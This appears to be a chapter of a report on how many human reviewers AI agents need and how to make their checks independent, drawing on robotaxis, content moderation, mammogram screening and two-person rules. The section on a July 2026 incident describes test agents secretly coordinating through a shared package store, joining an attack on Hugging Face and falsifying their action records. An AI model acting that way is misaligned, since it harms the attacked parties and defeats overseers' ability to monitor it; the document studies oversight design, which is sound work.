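The delays also affected Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which depended on the company's staff too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the city's hearing, Waymo attributed both the slow hotline and the slow replies to the surge in requests for assistance, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco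 counts three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but says its records are not comprehensive.

It is reasonable for one car to stop and ask for confirmation when a signal is doubtful, but many cars doing so on the same streets create a hazard. Waymo had designed the confirmation step for an earlier and smaller deployment. It responded mainly by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they ask less often. This should prevent the same surge from happening again, but the next one may have a cause that nobody has programmed into the cars. Hiring enough people for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so a company also needs a way to reduce demand safely when the queue grows. Waymo eventually did this by pausing the service and telling its cars to pull over and park.

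### How many machines can one person supervise?

In 2003, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (the *neglect time*) and how long a person then needs to deal with it (the *interaction time*):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

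Each agent in the fleet of 1,000 proposes a consequential action every three minutes. It can work unattended for two and a half minutes and then needs half a minute of review, so its fan-out, the number of such agents one reviewer can handle, is 180 / 30 = 6. This agrees with the earlier figure of 167 busy reviewers. With the filter, each agent needs a person only once every two and a half hours on average, and the fan-out rises to 300.

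Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes each robot needs help only when the operator is free. It leaves out the time robots spend waiting for help and the time the operator needs to recall what each one was doing. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell added such delays to a simulation of one operator controlling several drones. Their estimates of how many drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of delays in noticing that a drone needed attention.

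Fan-out also has a serious weakness as a measure for oversight, because it appears to improve when overseers stop paying attention. In the unfiltered fleet, a reviewer who clicks "Approve" after one second has a fan-out of about 150, compared with 6 for one who reads each command. A company that tries to raise fan-out should therefore count misses at the same time.

### Robotaxis and social media

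Waymo provides the clearest real-world figures for how many machines a team supports. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per worker, whereas each Uber test car in 2018 had its own operator. Keeping 70 workers on duty around the clock would take a staff of about 340, each working 35 hours a week.

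The two jobs differ, though, because Uber's operator had to watch the road constantly and be ready to brake, while Waymo's remote workers respond only when a car requests help. They do not monitor the cars, and a car may reject their advice. They could not have prevented the Uber accident, because the car would have had to detect the danger and request help in time. Waymo also keeps a separate team for harder work, such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision, so its staffing depends on the expertise needed as well as the amount of work.

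Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If all 70 workers were busy every second, they could give each ride less than two minutes of help on average, and the true figure must be lower. If all 3,000 cars requested a 30-second confirmation at the same moment, the last would wait about 21 minutes. The distance to workers abroad adds far less delay, typically a quarter of a second each way.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much help the cars need. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A ratio of 43 to 1 could mean that the cars rarely need help, or that the workers are nearly always busy. The workers can also introduce errors. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect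 information from a remote worker. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Content moderation, where people decide whether posts break a social network's rules, involves far larger teams. In 2020, Paul Barrett of New York University reported that Facebook had about 15,000 moderators, most employed by contractors, and that users and software flagged about three million items a day. Reviewing each item for 30 seconds would take about 7,100 people, assuming the same utilisation and working week as in the example. Facebook had about twice as many, enough for about a minute per item. Part of the difference may be due to the range of expertise required, since the moderators worked in more than 50 languages.

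Even with that many people, Facebook still made many mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. At three million items a day, that is some 300,000 errors, including harmless posts removed and harmful ones left up. A social network can tolerate this error rate because it can often restore or remove a post later, but the same rate would be unacceptable for catastrophic actions.

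### What review costs

People can cost more than the AI they review. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that for a customer-service agent in banking, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of variable running costs, and model usage fees for only 20 to 25 per cent. These shares exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. For tasks that use a lot of computing, such as writing code, the model's share can be much higher. McKinsey bases the estimate on its own analysis and sells advice on such projects.

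For agents that open accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of cases. If the same cost shares apply, reviewing every case would make the variable cost 4 to 7.5 times as high. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use filters and samples, and McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person.

Its figures can also be used to estimate the cost of one review. In one example, doubling new customers from 2,500 to 5,000 a year adds about $5,000 to the agent's costs, or $2 per extra customer. If people account for 70 to 75 per cent of that cost and review 10 to 20 per cent of cases, each review costs between $7 and $15, enough for perhaps ten minutes of an expert's time. This estimate is rough because it combines examples that may describe different agents. At ten minutes per review instead of 30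 seconds, the fleet that escalates 2 per cent of its actions would need about 460 staff instead of 23.

McKinsey expects oversight to become less necessary in some jobs as agents become more reliable. Correcting errors should take less work, but finding each remaining error will take more, as it did with the careful Pong agent. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds per action encounters a harmful one after about eight hours on average. If one in 100,000 is harmful, it takes more than 800 hours. A company that cuts its review staff in step with the error rate will therefore discover new kinds of error more slowly.

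### Reading the messages of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

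Reading all of these messages at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks for one person. Reading them over the five days in which the agents wrote them would keep about five people busy around the clock. A large company could afford that, so the volume of messages alone doesn't explain why human oversight would have been difficult.

Thirty seconds would often have been too short to review a message. Some messages were long strings of abbreviations that assumed knowledge of the agents' earlier work. To understand them, reviewers would also have needed the agents' own records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of these records, all extremely long. During six days at OpenAI, they had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents, and they used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

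The workload was also very uneven. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages between them. Activity peaked on 11 July, the day the attack began, when most of the agents using the message board joined it. A team sized for the average would have fallen behind when its decisions mattered most. Agents also handed out tasks to other agents, so their requests for approval would have been far from independent.

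An overseer would first have had to know that the message board existed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and nobody intended them to talk to each other. A reviewer assigned to a single agent would have seen only part of a plan that hundreds of agents shared.

The agents had also found a way to run one command while their record showed another. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained at least one passage falsified in this or a similar way, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Hiring more people to read the records would not have helped with those passages, because every reader would have seen the same harmless command.

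## Do more reviewers catch more harmful actions?

Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, either can block an action alone, and their misses are independent. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it, which happens 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first's verdict, copies it 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise judges independently. After the first reviewer has missed an action, the second misses it too with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.37 = 3.7 per cent of harmful actions. That is much better than the 10 per cent one reviewer misses, but nearly four times the 1 per cent that two fully independent reviewers would miss.

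Reviewers can also miss the same actions without copying each other. Suppose that 5 in every 100 harmful actions look safe to everyone, like the change that ruined the backup, and that each reviewer independently misses another 5 of the remaining 95. Each still misses 10 per cent. Two reviewers together miss 5.3 per cent, and fifty still miss 5 per cent.

### Who has to agree

Letting either reviewer block also adds up their false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 2 per cent of safe actions, and all errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows:

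| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 2% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 1% | 4.0% |
| Two reviewers, both must block | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three reviewers, a majority must block | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Requiring a majority of three reviewers to block an action reduces both kinds of error, because two people have to make the same mistake. But it is the wrong rule for catastrophic actions, because it misses 28 times as many as letting any one of the three block. Majority voting also works only if reviewers are right more often than not. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Three such testers would miss about 95 per cent if they decided by majority, and about 64 per cent if any one of them could block.

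An organisation can get the same error rates as a three-reviewer majority vote with less work by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which is known as *arbitration*. In this example, the first two would disagree on about 4 per cent of safe actions and 18 per cent of harmful ones, so the third would have little to do.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence from real work, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that radiologists missed. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without seeing each other's verdict, and either can recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 of these examinations. The first readers found 616 cancers and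 the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13 per cent. False alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842. The first readers raised about four false alarms for each cancer they found, while the second readers added more than six for each additional cancer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how independent the readers' misses were. Another 162 cancers were found before the women's next screening, and 6 more were found because the staff member who took the images had flagged them. If all 168 were visible on the mammograms, the first readers missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29 per cent. An equally good and fully independent second reader would have caught 71 per cent of those 250, but the actual second readers caught 33 per cent.

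The estimate depends heavily on how many of the 162 later cancers were visible at the examination, because some will have grown afterwards. If half were visible, the two radiologists together missed about 11 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for independent readers. If none were visible, there is no sign that their misses were related. The radiologists were not fully independent in any case, since both could see the opinion of the person who took the images.

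The 82 additional cancers were mostly small or at a very early stage, and Coolen and colleagues note that some cancers of this kind never cause illness. The second reader may therefore have prevented less harm than we might infer from the 13 per cent figure. Coolen and colleagues also can't be sure that the first readers would have worked in the same way without a second reader. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) used data from 28,636 women and, according to Coolen and colleagues, found no significant increase in cancers detected. That study had a smaller sample, and the programme it examined sent disagreements to arbitration.

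England also uses arbitration, which reduces recalls and causes few cancers to be missed, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Some English centres hide the first reader's verdict from the second reader and others don't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices among 1.12 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, visibility made no difference.

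So the second readers tended to follow a colleague's decision to recall a woman, but not a decision that her mammogram was clear. This may be because nearly every mammogram is clear, so a "clear" verdict gives the second reader little information. The comparison found no clear effect on the number of cancers detected. It is also observational, and first readers recalled fewer women at centres that hid their verdicts from second readers. Hiding the verdicts cannot explain that difference. But in an earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, pairs of readers without arbitration found 83 per cent of cancers when verdicts were hidden and 76 per cent when they were visible.

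The second reader can be software. In a British trial described in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one reader using software that marked suspicious areas found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two human readers found 7.06. The reader with software recalled more women, 3.9 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent. The software was of an older kind, and because the reader could see its marks, the trial tested an aid rather than an independent second opinion.

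### Two people and one automatic aid

Overseers who rely on a machine's account of events may get less from a colleague than mammogram readers do, since mammogram readers look at the evidence itself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on the kind of simulated flying task described earlier. The automatic aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice six times, but the gauges and map were always accurate.

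On average, participants missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the 6 pieces of wrong advice. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If someone working alone misses 31 per cent of such events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10 per cent. A study of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, though it might not have detected a small one.

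The second crew member was only a partial second reviewer. One student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The result is still relevant, because many real second reviewers also have another job to do. Both crew members also had the same reason to relax, because they used the same aid and it was usually right.

Skitka tested other remedies at the same time. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's advice did not significantly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. A short lesson on automation bias did help, and it helped more on this task than adding a second person. Participants who received the lesson followed 2.59 of the 6 pieces of wrong advice, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, although they missed just as many unannounced events.

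### Less effort and less responsibility

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

A team can miss fewer harmful actions than one person even if each member misses twice as many as they would alone. Suppose a reviewer who misses 10 per cent alone misses 20 per cent in a group of three. If any one of them can block an action, the group misses only 0.8 per cent. If a majority must block, it misses 10.4 per cent, slightly more than one person working alone. When any one can block, each of the three would have to miss more than 46 per cent before the group did worse than that person. These figures assume that the reviewers' misses are independent, but reviewers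 who make less effort in a group are probably also more likely to copy each other.

Sometimes the loss of effort cancels the whole benefit of adding people. In 1968, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom, on which one speaker then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 per cent sought help before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent among those who believed four others were. If people in real groups acted at these rates and decided independently, someone would have sought help in about 86 per cent of groups of two and 84 per cent of groups of five, about the same as for a lone witness.

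This is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less obliged to act because others could. It can also affect trained professionals. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The check could fail even if neither pilot was lazy, because the second pilot's report could be mistaken for agreement.

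A job description can create the same gap. In the 2026 framework's hiring case, Gaube and colleagues describe hypothetical software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager decides whether to trust each score, and a technician watches for unfair patterns across groups. The manager could easily assume that the technician has dealt with accents, while the technician assumes that the manager ignores scores from bad recordings.

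Gaube and colleagues recommend clearer roles and accountability, although they did not observe this failure in practice. In their air traffic control example, they list unclear responsibilities between a controller and a supervisor as a similar danger.

### When extra guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan took this argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less safe, for three reasons:

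- *Common-mode error*: an added part can bring down all the others. A fourth engine protects an aircraft from losing all its thrust, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire. Similarly, one more guard is one more person who might be working for the terrorists.
- *Social shirking*: guards relax because they expect others to do the work.
- *Overcompensation*: the people in charge take greater risks because they feel protected. A company might, for instance, give an agent wider permissions because two people now approve its commands.

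To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard stops 75 per cent of attacks and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal issue, tried milder assumptions. Multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every addition gives very different totals:

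| Guards | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Times 0.85 | Times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data show which column is right, and Bunn thinks the relationship between guard numbers and security probably differs between sites and cultures. He finds Sagan's version the least plausible, because many sites employ far more than six guards and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. Sagan's argument shows that adding people can backfire, but not that it usually does, and even in his numbers, two guards are better than one.

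Bunn adds that how an organisation expands matters. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants had met the new security requirements with longer hours, hurried background checks and less training. A company that doubles its number of reviewers in a month may have the same problems.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltrators made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The result depends partly on assuming that the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as their number grows. An organisation that expanded both together might avoid the backfire.

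Bunn's most useful suggestion is to measure the effect of adding guards. Nuclear plants already stage mock attacks, and the results could show how guard forces of different sizes perform. A company could test overseers the same way, by planting the same harmful commands among those reviewed by one, two and three people and counting how many each group fails to block.

### Two-person rules

Organisations that handle nuclear weapons require at least two people to be present wherever one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In American missile silos, two officers must turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Either officer can prevent a launch by refusing, so this is an example of the rule that any one reviewer can block an action.

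Two-person rules mainly protect against an insider who is malicious, bribed or mentally unwell. According to *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would misuse their access. If 50 employees can each act alone, the chance that at least one would misuse it is about 5 per cent. If two randomly assigned employees must act together, the chance that both would misuse it is about one in a million, assuming neither recruits the other.

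A two-person rule gives much less protection against an error that both people share. Two launch officers check that an order is authentic, but nobody asks either of them whether it is wise. Similarly, the rule would stop one bribed employee from approving an AI agent's theft of customer records, but it would do little if both employees wrongly believed that the "test" database held test data. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches is aimed more at honest mistakes, so its effectiveness depends on how independently the two people work.

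Sagan's worry about extra insiders also depends on the voting rule. If any one member can approve an action alone, each new member gives an attacker another way to get a harmful action approved. Under a unanimous rule, a malicious new member can block safe actions but cannot let a harmful one through.

### Making errors more independent

An organisation has several ways to keep reviewers from missing the same things.

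A second reviewer is more likely to catch a harmful action if the two reviewers have separate information. Suppose an agent says it is deleting a test database. If both reviewers rely on that description, an error in it can mislead them both. If one of them checks the date of the latest customer order in the database, that reviewer may discover that the database is in live use. This takes more work than showing both reviewers the same screen, but without it the second review may add very little.

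Reviewers with different expertise are less likely to share a blind spot. In the backup case, a second security specialist would probably have missed the danger too, because recognising it required knowledge of the backup program. But if only one reviewer can recognise a particular danger, the team will miss it as often as that person does. To get both breadth and a second opinion, the company needs two people in each field.

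It is easy to hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have recorded one, and software can enforce this. The English evidence suggests that the gain may be modest. Hiding verdicts also fails if reviewers can infer them in some other way. For example, an overseer who knows that colleagues pass on only actions they have approved can tell that any action that arrives was approved.

Reviewers are less likely to shirk when each is responsible for a specific question. If two people are told only to review an action, each can leave the work to the other. But if one must confirm that nobody uses the database and the other must confirm that someone has restored a backup successfully, neither can rely on the other to answer their question. Both should also judge the action as a whole, because otherwise only one person would check for each danger. If the organisation records each reviewer's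 judgement, and not just the team's decision, it can also score reviewers individually on planted cases.

### Dividing one judgement among many people

So far, each reviewer has judged the whole action, but a team can also divide a judgement that is too large for one person. Christiano proposed that an overseer facing a hard question could pass parts of it to assistants, who could divide their parts further. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested such schemes with people. *Factored evaluation* means judging an answer or plan by splitting the judgement into small questions, each of which someone can answer without knowing the rest.

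In the backup case, it might work like this:

1. A coordinator asks which programs keep files in the temporary folder.
2. For each program, a different reviewer looks up how long it needs its files. The reviewer who gets the backup program answers "up to seven days".
3. The coordinator compares the answers with the proposed limit of three days and blocks the change.

Nobody had to understand the whole system, but the coordinator had to think of the right question. The original overseer's main failure was not thinking of it.

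*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports an experiment in which Ought's staff prepared short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the film review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

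A simple calculation may help explain why disagreement does so much damage. Suppose 20 people each check one part of a plan, with the usual error rates of 10 per cent for misses and 2 per cent for false alarms. If one part is harmful, only one person sees it, so the team still misses it 10 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent of safe plans set off at least one false alarm, because any of the 20 people can raise one. Putting two people on each part cuts misses to 1 per cent but raises false alarms to 55 per cent of safe plans, all of which someone has to re-examine.

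OpenAI used a similar division in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short passages and then summarised those summaries, so people could judge each summary without reading the whole book. About 5 per cent of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, but many read like lists of events. Whoever summarises an early chapter of a detective novel, for example, has no reason to keep a detail that only matters much later in the book.

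The most serious objection to dividing up the review of harmful actions is that some harms are visible only to someone who sees all the steps together. In the example of the customers' addresses in the shared folder, a coordinator could catch the problem by comparing the reports on the two steps, but only if one report mentioned the addresses and the other mentioned the public access. The reviewers would have to record details without knowing which ones mattered.

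When reviewers judge parts separately, they can also overlook small doubts that add up. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people argued opposite answers before a judge. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long that the opponent, despite knowing it was wrong, could not find the faulty step. Similarly, if each of a plan's 100 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, each reviewer can reasonably approve their own step even though the whole plan is probably unsafe.

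Factored evaluation works best when the parts have few connections and those connections are known. A coordinator could also ask about combinations of parts, and better questions might reveal the hidden details, but the experiments have not shown that people can do this reliably for systems as interconnected as a company's servers.

### The cost of communication

Dividing a judgement also takes time. Suppose one expert needs five minutes to review each part of a 20-part plan, or 100 minutes in total. If 20 people share the work, each may need five minutes to read the background, five to judge one part and three to write up the result. The coordinator spends another 30 minutes dividing the plan and 20 reading the reports. The review then finishes in 63 minutes but takes 310 minutes of work. Adding people can't make it much faster, because the coordinator's tasks take up 50 of the 63 minutes.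 The extra work is reasonable if no single expert could judge the plan, but hard to justify if one could.

Reviewers who talk to each other are more likely to notice that two parts interact. But 20 people form 190 pairs, so not every pair can talk, and a confident colleague's mistake can spread to the whole team. If the team has time, a sensible compromise is for everyone to record a verdict before the discussion, and for an objection to stand until someone answers it with evidence.
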